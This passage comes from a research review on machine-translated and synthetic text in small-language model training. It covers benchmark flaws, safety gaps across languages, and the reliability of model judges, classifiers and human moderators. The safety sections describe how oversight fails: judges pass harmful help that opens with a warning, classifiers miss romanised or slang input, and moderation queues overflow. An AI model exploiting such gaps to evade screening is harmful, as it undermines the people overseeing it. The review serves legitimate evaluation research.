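| Sailor2 (Southeast Asian languages) | 69.6 | 66.4 |

The model learned enough from translations alone to reason about situations familiar to English speakers, but it did no better than guessing on Indonesian ones. Further training narrowed the gap between its scores on the two tests from 11 points to 6.

Idahl and colleagues also found that models learned more about Norwegian idioms and local knowledge from native text, in both of the language's written standards. Translation can't add local knowledge that the English text lacks. Velasco and Roque reached a similar conclusion about recognising toxic language in Indonesian, which depends on knowing what people there find offensive.

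Idioms and natural phrasing are harder to judge, since a better translator might improve them. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simple software can detect the source language of a translation, which suggests that translations keep traces of it. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) avoids the problem by using no translated text when training models to respond fluently in smaller languages.

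### When a published corpus loses its label

Builders often share their translated corpora. In *Fineweb-Edu-Ar*, Alrashed, Khizbullin and Pugh (2024) released 202 billion tokens of Arabic translated from FineWeb-Edu. The Arabic text cost about $46,000 to produce, and they hoped that releasing it would help academic groups that couldn't afford to make their own. They warn that the translations are noisy and may contain too few facts about Arabic-speaking countries. They also cut each text into 200-token pieces before translating it, which could break a sentence in the middle.

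A developer who downloads the corpus can take all this into account. But if someone copies the articles onto a website, a crawler will collect them as ordinary Arabic pages, and a developer who then adds the labelled corpus to the crawled text could end up with the same articles twice. Nobody appears to have documented a case of this, and published corpora usually sit in large data files, which web crawlers are unlikely to read as pages.

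Even a small amount of synthetic text reposted online would matter for a small language. The Maltese part of *MultiSynt/MT* is 182 times the size of HPLT's latest crawled Maltese corpus, and the Irish part is 153 times the size of the corresponding Irish corpus. If websites reposted 1% of the Maltese translations and a crawler collected all the reposted text, about two thirds of the enlarged corpus would be machine translation from this one source.

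Publishing a corpus of translations openly could help corpus builders filter copies of it out of crawled text. They already remove near-duplicates by comparing runs of words, and they could compare crawled pages with the published translations in the same way. This would catch direct copies and lightly edited ones, but not new text from a model trained on the translations, because those sentences aren't in the published corpus.

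## Effects on accuracy and on the tests that measure it

Machine text is already mixed into crawled pages, so researchers can't easily compare models trained with and without it. They mostly have to judge its effect from models' mistakes and test scores. A model may write bad Greenlandic because it has seen too little Greenlandic (scarcity) or because much of what it has seen is wrong (contamination). The mistakes can look the same, but the remedy for scarcity is to add text, even if machines write some of it, while the remedy for contamination is to remove text.

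### Reported errors and their dates

The best-known example is from Judah's September 2025 report for *MIT Technology Review*, in which neither ChatGPT nor Google Translate could count to ten in Greenlandic. Contamination is a plausible cause, given the state of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but a model that had seen very few Greenlandic numbers could fail in the same way. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with current models, so it is evidence only about 2025.

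*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) documents errors in science questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, translated from English into Icelandic. For "bi-flagellate", which describes a cell with two whip-like tails, one version has *tvíflagella*, a half-borrowed word that doesn't exist in Icelandic. Another version leaves "bi-flagellate autotroph" in English. In a separate dataset, the same model invented a feminine form of the Icelandic word for "writer" because the dataset's design required one, although Icelandic normally uses the masculine noun for everyone.

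These errors don't show what caused them either. The model may never have seen the right biological term, since such terms are rare in any corpus, or it may have learned from badly translated biology pages. Tracing a wrong fact from a bad article to a model's answer would give clearer evidence of contamination, but no one seems to have documented such a case.

Popular accounts of chatbot errors often leave out when the errors occurred. For example, Global Voices warned in April 2026 that asking ChatGPT for an email in Tamil may produce a muddled draft in English, but it did not say which version did this or when.

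A shortage of text can by itself lead to very poor translations. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web, so there is little for machine translation to contaminate. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 on Kalamang when it translated without help. The measure, chrF++, runs from 0 to 100 and counts the letters and words that a translation shares with a human one. Giving a model sections of a Kalamang grammar book supplied some of the information it had lacked and raised the best score to 27.8. A grammar book was less useful for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, and Mandan, a Native American language, where training on human-translated sentences worked much better.

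### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the two causes, researchers could train the same model on three corpora in one language. The sizes here are invented.

| Corpus | Human words | Machine words |
|---|---|---|
| Large human | 100 million | none |
| Mixed | 20 million | 80 million |
| Small human | 20 million | none |

The large human corpus and the mixed one are the same size, so a difference between the models trained on them would measure the harm from contamination. The difference between models trained on the large and small human corpora would measure the harm from scarcity. Comparing the mixed corpus with the small human one would show whether adding machine text is better than adding no text. All three corpora should cover similar subjects, or differences in topic would also affect the results.

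No one appears to have run this experiment in a small language. The smallest languages don't have the 100 million human-written words it requires, but researchers could simulate a small language by leaving out most of the text from a larger one.

The Tamil experiment by Velasco and Roque comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, because its native and translated corpora are almost the same size. The models trained on native text did better on grammar, by about 4 points on average. But in a test of classifying Tamil texts as positive or negative, the models trained on translations scored higher at every size, with 88.4 to 90.6 compared with 84.8 to 87.1. Velasco and Roque had trained all the models for that test on machine-translated reviews, which may have favored the models already trained on translated Tamil.

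The Indonesian results show why the training corpora should be the same size. Models trained on translations were 9 to 10 points worse at recognising toxic language, but the native corpus was also about 50% larger, so the experiment can't separate the effects of translation and having less text.

*BhashaKritika* (2025) tried something similar for Indian languages. It trained a one-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of web text, then gave one copy three more passes over the same text and another copy new synthetic text. Both copies scored about what guessing would produce, with 50.9% and 51.2% on a cause-and-effect test with two possible answers, and 23.5% and 23.6% on an exam with four choices. The paper concludes from the similar scores that synthetic text is a viable substitute when web text is limited, but neither copy had learned to do these tasks, so the tests couldn't show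 which training text was better.

In the Chichewa experiment by Zamir and colleagues, using GPT-5 to rewrite the web pages slightly raised the model's average score. This is weak evidence that machine wording is not very harmful in itself, because GPT-5 may have corrected enough mistakes to offset any harm, and the mostly machine-translated tests were a poor check on natural wording. The team used the full GPT-5 because it expected a smaller model's errors to carry over into training.

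Machine rewriting can also reduce accuracy even when no model is trained on the rewritten text. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, had models look up English news articles to answer more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions. The models made clearly more mistakes with articles rewritten by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash than with the originals, while rewriting by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini made little difference. One original article reported that President Macron of France had questioned how Ukraine was supposed to protect the city of Kharkiv. The rewritten version mentioned Macron and the United Kingdom together in a vaguer sentence, which made it harder to answer a question whose answer was France. Rewriting by the newer Gemini 3 lost less information.

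On this evidence, replacing all the native text with translations lowers grammar scores by a few points and local knowledge scores by more, while some other scores rise. Scarcity therefore seems more likely than contamination to be the main cause of poor performance in small languages. But the evidence on contamination comes mostly from competent translations of decent English pages, and the garbled text in a real crawl could do more damage.

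### How far behind small languages are

Even a leading model can be much less accurate in some languages than in others. In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on exam questions in English, Latvian and Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. Native speakers helped select and adapt the questions. OpenAI's o1, the best of the eight, answered 92.8% correctly in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, which means it made about four times as many mistakes in Giriama as in English.

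These scores are from March 2025, and o1 is now several generations old. There seem to be no published results for 2026 models on the same questions, so it is unclear whether the gap is closing. The gap on this test will probably shrink anyway, because the English score can rise by only 7.2 points, while the Giriama score can rise by 29.2. Models could still score much lower in Giriama than in English on a harder exam.

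Multiple-choice exams also don't test whether a model can write the language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports human grades for 1,415 answers by eight models to open questions in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. Graders gave each answer up to two points apiece for accuracy, depth, quality of Igbo and suitability to the situation. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.3 out of 8, and its scores for cultural knowledge were five times those of the next best model. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and there is no equivalent English result for comparison.

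### Flawed questions in Icelandic

A model can score low in a small language because the test is flawed. Ingimundarson and colleagues had three specialists in Icelandic linguistics check 1,736 items from twelve tests and label each one valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last category covered wrong answers and clearly poor machine translation.

None of the sampled items in the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense, were labelled valid. In a machine-translated version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, less than 10% were valid, though that sample had only 28 items. Two translations of ARC, a set of American school science questions, had more valid items. In the one from EuroEval, a European project that ranks models, 20% of items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In the one from the Icelandic company Miðeind, 55% were valid and 7% were severely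 flawed.

Some of the errors are easy to see without knowing Icelandic. Miðeind's translation replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about removing bacteria from milk. One item in EuroEval's data consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

Such errors can exaggerate the gap between languages. Suppose a model knows every answer in both Icelandic and English, but has to guess among four options on the 37% of Icelandic items with severe flaws. It would score about 72% in Icelandic and 100% in English. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can often work out what a clumsy translation means. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws affect models' scores or rankings.

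Another weakness of the audit is that the specialists knew which tests were machine-made. They also often disagreed about how severe the flaws were in the worst ones. The two leaderboards leave out some of these tests. Miðeind's leaderboard doesn't use HellaSwag, and EuroEval doesn't publish results for it.

Tests made by people had faults too. One dataset pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with a text about Kim Jong-Un. But the specialists found no severely flawed items in the Icelandic version of WinoGrande, a reasoning test that people had translated and adapted.

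Translators may also have used machine translation for Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages and varieties, although its makers state that fluent experts translated it without such software. In one Icelandic question about places, the correct answer should be Turkey, but the option is *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues think that a translator used software, since nobody fluent in both languages would make that mistake.

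### Machine translations as the answer key

Translation tests usually score a system by how closely its output matches a reference translation. If the reference is itself a machine translation, the score partly measures how closely the system's output resembles that of the machine that produced it.

Huang and colleagues tested this with Flores, a standard set of Wikipedia sentences that people have translated into many languages. They kept the English originals, replaced the human translations in eleven languages with GPT-4o-mini's, and scored three families of translation systems against both versions. Most scores were higher against the GPT-4o-mini version. In French, a University of Helsinki system scored 88.4 against the human translations and Meta's NLLB scored 87.0. Against the GPT-4o-mini translations, NLLB scored 96.8 and the Helsinki system 89.4, although neither system had changed.

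These figures are BLEU scores, which measure how many of a translation's words and short runs of words also appear in the reference. A simplified version that counts only single words shows how the order of two systems can reverse when the reference changes. Suppose both systems translate the same sentence into English and are scored against two references. A human translator wrote "heavy rain shut the road for two days", and a language model wrote "the road was closed for two days due to heavy rain". The table gives the share of each system's words that appear in each reference.

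| System's translation | Human reference | Machine reference |
|---|---|---|
| A: "the road was closed for two days because of heavy rain" | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| B: "heavy rain shut the road for a couple of days" | 7 of 10 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Both translations are good. System B scores higher against the human reference because it also uses "heavy rain shut the road", and system A scores higher against the machine reference because it uses the same plain construction as the language model. Translation systems tend to use common, predictable wording, so their translations are often closer to one another than to a person's.

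The experiment simulates an extreme case because it replaced every reference at once. Its BLEU scores are also oddly high. Good systems usually get about 50 for English to French on Flores, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. All eleven languages are widely used. In a small language, a machine-generated reference might be plainly wrong, and a system that made the same mistake could then score higher than one that translated correctly.

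### Tests translated from English

A translated test can favour models trained on translations, even if every question is correct. In the Norwegian experiment by Idahl and colleagues, the models trained on native text led on idioms and local knowledge throughout training. But the models trained on translations were ahead later in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

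On the two adapted tests alone, translations looked like the better training text, but the broader set of Norwegian tests favoured native text. Part of the advantage on the adapted tests may be real, since the models probably learned useful general knowledge from the English source pages. But a small language may have few tests written by its own speakers, and without them nobody would notice what the models had failed to learn.

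### When the model, the test and the grader share the same faults

A decline would be hardest to detect if it affected the model, the test and the grader together. Suppose a model is trained on translations that overuse one of the four common Māori words for "we". If similar software translated the test questions, they will overuse the same word, and a language model that grades the answers may rate it as natural because it was trained on similar text. Each generation of models could use the other three words less while the scores stayed level or even rose.

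Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language as a translation test, in languages including Bemba and Aymara. When a model both wrote the test and graded the translations, it ranked itself first on average. Part of this bias came from the texts. All three models used a narrower range of words than the human-written Flores texts, and 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive. A model tended to translate its own repetitive texts better than the other models did, so the repetition raised its score.

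Graders can have a similar preference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that GPT-4o tended to prefer machine-translated text to human-written text, most strongly in low-resource languages. The human-written text came from Belebele, so in most languages it was itself translated from English, some of it possibly by machine. The study therefore doesn't directly compare machine translation with text first written in the language.

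The study by Idahl and colleagues suggests that such a grader can miss differences that people notice. Its automatic fluency ratings showed no disadvantage for models trained on translations. But in blind comparisons in Swedish, Finnish, Spanish, Dutch and Danish, people more often preferred the models trained on native text. They preferred the models trained on translations only in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. The disagreement could be partly chance, because there were only 482 human judgments, half of them in Swedish and only 20 in Spanish. Still, it weakens the automatic ratings as evidence that translationese does little harm.

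A test can detect a shared decline only if at least part of it comes from people who know the language. Ingimundarson and colleagues suggest using material from Icelandic schools, which people have already written and checked. Many small languages have no equivalent, because their speakers go to school in another language.

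## Effects on safety behaviour and on oversight

A model can be unsafe in a small language as well as inaccurate. Its *safety behaviour* is how it handles requests that could lead to harm. It should refuse to help with a fraud, for example, and take care when someone asks about an overdose. *Oversight* is how people notice that a model is going wrong. Synthetic text could damage both, but most of the evidence measures gaps between languages without showing what caused them. A shortage of text could also explain these gaps, as it could for accuracy.

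### How models learn to refuse

A model trained only to predict text will write a fake invoice just as it will write a recipe, so developers add safety training. They train it on example conversations in which the assistant declines a harmful request or answers a sensitive one carefully. Then they use pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, to make the model more likely to give the better answer. No set of examples can cover every request, so the model has to generalise, including from one language to another.

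Most published safety data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were only in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, who reviewed nearly 300 safety publications and found that even large non-English languages received minimal attention and that the gap was widening.

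Writing new examples takes people who know the language and are willing to read disturbing material, so researchers often translate English ones. For instance, *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly models preferred the safer of two answers in six languages. It used Google Translate to translate 100 English examples into the other five languages, including Swahili and Bengali.

Machine-translated safety examples are a form of data augmentation, but they can be poorly suited to speakers of the target language. An example answer written for Americans may tell a suicidal person to call an American phone number, and translating the answer into Swahili won't replace that number with one that works in Tanzania. But without translations there may be no safety examples in Swahili, so even poor ones could be an improvement.

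English safety training carries over to other languages only in part. The Taiwanese paper cites Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that English training against bias and toxic language had some effect in other languages but often made the writing in them worse. The effect varied with how much text in the language was in the model's pretraining data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that harmful requests in low-resource languages, whether translated literally or adapted to the local culture, were only weakly connected to the patterns the models had learned for harmful requests in English. The study presents this as a correlation, not as a cause of unsafe answers.

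Both findings fit the scarcity explanation. A model trained on little Swahili has fewer examples from which to learn that a Swahili request means the same as an English one. Contamination could have a similar effect if the Swahili text was mostly translated lifestyle articles, which rarely mention violence or abuse. But neither study separated human text from machine text.

### Safety tests in ten languages

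*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The bodies used 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. People and software translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though some translated sets were incomplete. Two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts, and speakers of each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant.

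Averaged over languages, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not specify which model got which score. Other languages tended to score slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. Mandarin and Japanese also scored lower, so the gap is not confined to small languages. In the privacy category, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

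In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category. Both presumably learned from a similar Swahili web, so contamination of that web is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The developers' choices of training data and safety methods seem a better explanation.

These results are indicative, as Vij and colleagues say. The study used one run for each language and few human judges. With 699 prompts, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance.

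*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, finds that safeguards have been weaker in underrepresented languages. It also concludes that tests translated from English miss harms rooted in a particular culture, and that African languages have especially few safety tests. A model can therefore appear equally safe in two languages on a translated test that doesn't cover local scams, ethnic slurs or dangerous folk remedies.

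Developers publish some multilingual results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of these requests without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), and to 99.53% in Anthropic's chat product, which adds one. It refused almost no benign requests in either setting.

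None of the seven is a small language, and the headline figures combine their results. If each language counted equally, a score of 94.7% could mean 94.7% in all seven, or 96.3% in six and 85% in the seventh. Some outside tests cover more languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes 18 languages in its evaluation of seven models.

### Garbled answers

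A model's poor writing can distort its safety score. One Telugu prompt in the joint test asked whether a named man in Yokohama was another person's biological parent. The model replied with a barely comprehensible passage in Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and wrote that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik. The reply revealed no private information, but only because the model failed to answer. Vij and colleagues found more such nonsense in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the better-resourced languages, and added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither category.

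*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests based on free writing often confuse safety with grammatical failure. The error can go either way, because a judge who asks only whether an answer enables a crime will pass gibberish as safe, while one who also requires relevance will fail it.

This makes it harder to track safety across generations of models. Suppose a model tries to answer 60% of harmful requests in both Telugu and English, but half of its Telugu answers are gibberish. It will help with only 30% of the Telugu requests and look safer in Telugu than in English. If its Telugu then improves, the measured harm will rise even though its safety training has not changed. Similarly, contamination that made a model less coherent could improve its safety score.

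### Gender bias after rounds of synthetic training

The multilingual tests compare finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of synthetic text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closer with a controlled experiment on social bias, but it covers only English and one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

They started with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and trained the model on them once. One version then trained on the same human biographies for four more rounds. The others trained for five rounds on biographies that the model had written, with a fresh set for each round. Proskurina and colleagues varied two things about the synthetic rounds:

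- In *seeded* generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was still human. In *few-shot* generation, it read three real biographies and wrote a new one.
- In *recursive* training, each round continued from the latest model. In *iterative* training, each round started again from the same earlier model, so only the text carried changes forward.

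In the bias test, the model read human-written biographies and chose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gap for each of the 28 professions is the share of men's biographies the model got right minus the share of women's. The bias score is the square root of the average squared gap, so a model that did equally well for men and women in every profession would score zero.

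| Rounds after the first | Human text only | Seeded, recursive | Seeded, iterative | Few-shot, recursive | Few-shot, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

The gap stayed between 11 and 13 with human text and was higher in every round with synthetic text, so repeated training alone doesn't explain the increase. The change varied by profession. After the first round, the model recognised women nurses 9 points more often than men nurses, and after five rounds of seeded recursive training the difference was 43 points. For attorneys, the advantage for men grew from 21 points to 49, but the gap for interior designers narrowed from 30 points to 21.

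Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The iterative results support this fairly well, since with seeded text the English MMLU exam score fell only from 42.1% to 39.1% over five rounds, while the bias gap rose by nearly 5 points. But in seeded recursive training, the biggest jump in bias came in the fourth round, after the exam score had dropped to 35.5%.

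Most of that drop came from training repeatedly on biographies rather than from the text being synthetic, since the exam score after four further rounds was 34.6% with human text and 33.8% with seeded recursive text. The paper also cites falling perplexity as a sign that the model seemed healthy, but it measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and perplexity measured that way is a poor guide to quality.

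In few-shot recursive training, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to its starting value. By the end, the model scored 24.6% on the four-choice exam, about chance level, and recognised professions less accurately overall. It may have become less biased because it was less sensitive to everything in the biographies, including gender.

Other measures of bias gave mixed results. The score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in seeded recursive training. In another test, the share of stereotyped sentences that the model preferred fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. On a third measure, the gap between how well the model predicted men's and women's biographies grew about as much with human text as with synthetic text.

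### Repeating the experiment in a small language

No one appears to have published an equivalent experiment in a small language. The existing one measures only gender bias, so it doesn't show whether recursive training makes a model more willing to help with fraud. To find out, researchers would need to use a model with safety training and test its refusals after every round.

The first obstacle is finding enough suitable text. The balanced set of biographies contains about two million tokens, which is small for English but a large share of a corpus of a few million words. Researchers would need biographies that people wrote in the language, preferably before machine text was common, with enough men and women in each profession to compare.

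The measure might also need to change. Swahili uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a Swahili biography may reveal gender only through a name or a word such as "mother". In some languages, stereotypes about ethnic groups, castes or regions could be more important to test than gender bias, and people who know the society would have to identify those stereotypes.

Much of the synthetic text in small languages is translated from English, but the biographies in this experiment came from the model itself. A more representative experiment would include a version trained on machine-translated English biographies, which might bring in English stereotypes instead of strengthening local ones. It would also need the human-only comparison, which Proskurina and colleagues needed to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of repeated training. Several runs of each version would help, because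 the gaps moved by 3 or 4 points from one round to the next.

### Models as judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers because this is much cheaper than hiring people. The method has been tested most thoroughly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mentioned such judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource work. Human checks were often inadequate, and most studies relied on a single judge.

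Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same answer the same grade in different languages. They took existing datasets with matching questions and correct answers, covering 25 languages in all, and asked five models to grade the answers. They measured consistency with *kappa*, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

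Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the figures they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

A low kappa doesn't always mean frequent disagreement. The table shows four of their results for yes-or-no verdicts, with agreement rates derived from the published acceptance rates and kappas.

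| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Agreement between two languages | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, maths questions | 85.0% | 80.5% | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3, maths questions | 64.3% | 58.6% | 54.1% | 0.10 |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every answer, which left little room for its agreement between languages to exceed chance, so its low kappa is not alarming by itself. Llama's result is more serious, because the model gave different verdicts on the same maths answer in about four out of ten comparisons between languages. Agreement between its verdicts on Telugu and English answers was almost no better than chance (kappa 0.002). Fu and Liu found the lowest consistency in low-resource languages, but all five judge models are now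 old.

Every answer in their study was correct, so the results show how often judges reject good answers, not how often they accept harmful ones. The joint test by Vij and colleagues is more relevant to safety, because people and a model judged the same responses. They disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and on no more than 5% in Swahili, Malay, Cantonese and English. These rates don't follow the amount of text in each language. They disagreed most often because a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the model often accepted.

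Newer studies of writing quality conflict. In *M-GATE* (2026), average grades from three model judges and three people had a correlation of about 0.8 over 100 items, and agreement was as close in low-resource languages as in large ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), which tested Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, the judges matched native speakers on grammar, but the correlation for overall correctness was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. The published figures imply about 100 rated items, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, still far below 0.8.

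Model judges sometimes give lower scores than native speakers do, though people often fear that they will overrate weak writing. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly scored a language tutor's answers higher than GPT-5.2 did. The difference was smallest for coherence and naturalness.

None of these studies shows that synthetic text made a judge worse. Training on it could lead a judge to treat translated wording as normal, which would fit GPT-4o's preference for machine translation in low-resource languages. Using several judges would not necessarily solve this. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same web pages, the vote is right only 80% of the time. The judges in *M-GATE* agreed with one another more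 than the human graders did, but their average matched the human average, so any shared fault in that test must have been small unless the human graders shared it.

### Classifiers that screen messages

Many chatbots and online platforms use *classifiers*, programs that score a message for signs of harm and block it or flag it for review. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and in a small language the cheapest way to get these is to translate English ones.

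Translated examples may look quite different from real messages. Many people type Telugu in Latin letters, and young people in Nairobi mix Swahili with English and local slang, but translation software normally produces Telugu script and standard Swahili. Translating English insults may also miss local ones that have no English equivalent.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful messages in standard Telugu script but only 50% of those in Latin letters, and that 60% of real messages use Latin letters. It would catch 68% of harmful messages overall. A test set made with the same translation software would still score it at 95%, so the developers would have no reason to look for a problem. These figures are invented, but the detector trained on Kazakh had a more extreme version of this weakness and missed everything when the alphabet changed.

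There is little direct evidence for small languages. The Taiwanese paper introduces a safety test and a classifier, Breeze Guard, for Mandarin as used in Taiwan. Its central hypothesis is that a classifier needs cultural knowledge from its original training and can't get enough from translated safety examples. That seems plausible, but Mandarin is one of the largest languages on the web. Velasco and Roque's Indonesian models offer some support for the hypothesis, since the ones trained on translations were worse at recognising toxic language, though they had also seen less text.

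Developers know when they have translated safety examples, so they can test the effect by collecting a few hundred real messages and having speakers label them. Contamination in the web text used to train the underlying model would be harder to detect. A classifier is usually built on a multilingual model already trained on web pages. If most of the Telugu in those pages came from translated articles, the classifier might misread slang even after training on good examples. A model trained on very little Telugu would have the same weakness, so that weakness alone wouldn't be evidence of contamination.

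### Human raters and moderators

Researchers still check model judges and classifiers against the judgments of people who speak the language. The Bashkir study concludes that native speakers remain necessary for judging whether the language is correct. Native speakers also understand context. The Canadian team that tested Cantonese found that the model judge couldn't take regional context into account and was too confident about whether something was fictional.

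Human judgment also has limits. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was safe, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. In a few cases, the model's output helped a reviewer reconsider. This may have improved the decision, but it also meant the reviewer's verdict was no longer an independent check on the model.

Synthetic text could weaken human review in the same way if raters use chatbots or translation software to save time. The Icelandic question that used the word for the bird "turkey" as the name of a country suggests that this already happens in supposedly human translation. The survey of model judges also mentions a project that used a language model to check human translations into low-resource languages. If the model gives higher scores to translated-sounding text, the check could push careful translators towards the model's style.

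Machine translation can also increase the reviewers' work. The Canadian team used Microsoft's Bing Translator to prepare the Cantonese test. The output kept slipping into Mandarin and simplified characters, which someone who spoke only English could not have noticed, so the team had to correct it heavily.

Moderators often see only posts that a user has reported or a classifier has flagged, so posts the classifier misses may never reach them. Large amounts of machine-written text would also take up their time. If a platform's one Faroese moderator could read all 400 posts queued each day and automated accounts raised the queue to 2,000, four fifths of the posts would go unread. This is an inference from how moderation works, and the safety tests described here did not measure it.

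### Public scrutiny by speakers

Ordinary users notice faults that testers never thought to look for, and a small language has fewer users to notice them. If 1% of speakers used a chatbot in their language in a given month, and one in a thousand of those users reported a bad answer, Telugu speakers would send 800 reports a month and Faroese speakers fewer than one. Small languages would have this disadvantage even without synthetic text.

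Synthetic text could reduce the number of reports further. If chatbots write a language badly, its speakers may use English or Danish instead and never see how the model behaves in their own. Those who keep using their own language may attribute a dangerous answer to the model's usual bad grammar. Learners who have read mostly machine text may not notice anything wrong. But obvious mistakes can make fluent speakers more suspicious, so better translation software might leave errors that fewer people notice. All of this is conjecture, since no study seems to have measured how speakers of a small language find or report unsafe answers.

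The bad articles in the Scots Wikipedia stayed up for years before the public noticed them, even though anyone could read them. Errors in a chatbot's answers are harder to catch because usually only the person who asked sees them. Someone who asks in Faroese how much of a medicine to give a child may not notice a wrong dose, because they don't know the right one.

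## Filtering machine text and adding human text

In the toy model, the long-run excess error is proportional to the ratio of machine-written to human-written words. Corpus builders can lower that ratio by removing machine text or adding human text. Every method of filtering out machine text misses some of it or also discards human text. Adding human text avoids this problem, but someone has to write, translate or transcribe it.

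### Rules for pages, sentences and dates

The most dependable filter, which the ParaCrawl team described to Thompson and colleagues, is a set of rules for spotting translation plug-ins. A corpus builder drops every page that matches the rules. This removes most of ParaCrawl's text in some small languages, but it would remove a smaller share of all web text because ParaCrawl collects only translated sentence pairs.

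The rules also require the page's original code, so a builder who has only the extracted text must go back to the crawl. A crude rule could delete human writing, because a site may load the same plug-in on the page that a person wrote. No such rule catches machine translations that people paste in by hand, as they did in the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Thompson and colleagues suggest multi-way parallelism as another filter. A corpus builder would match each sentence against the rest of the web and drop those that exist in, say, eight or more languages. This would remove mass-translated advice articles regardless of what software produced them, but not a chatbot's article that exists in only one language. It would also remove EU law from the Maltese corpus and scripture from the Dyula one, which might leave almost no Dyula text. The filter also can't distinguish an original from its translations,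 so it could remove a Faroese story because people had translated it widely.

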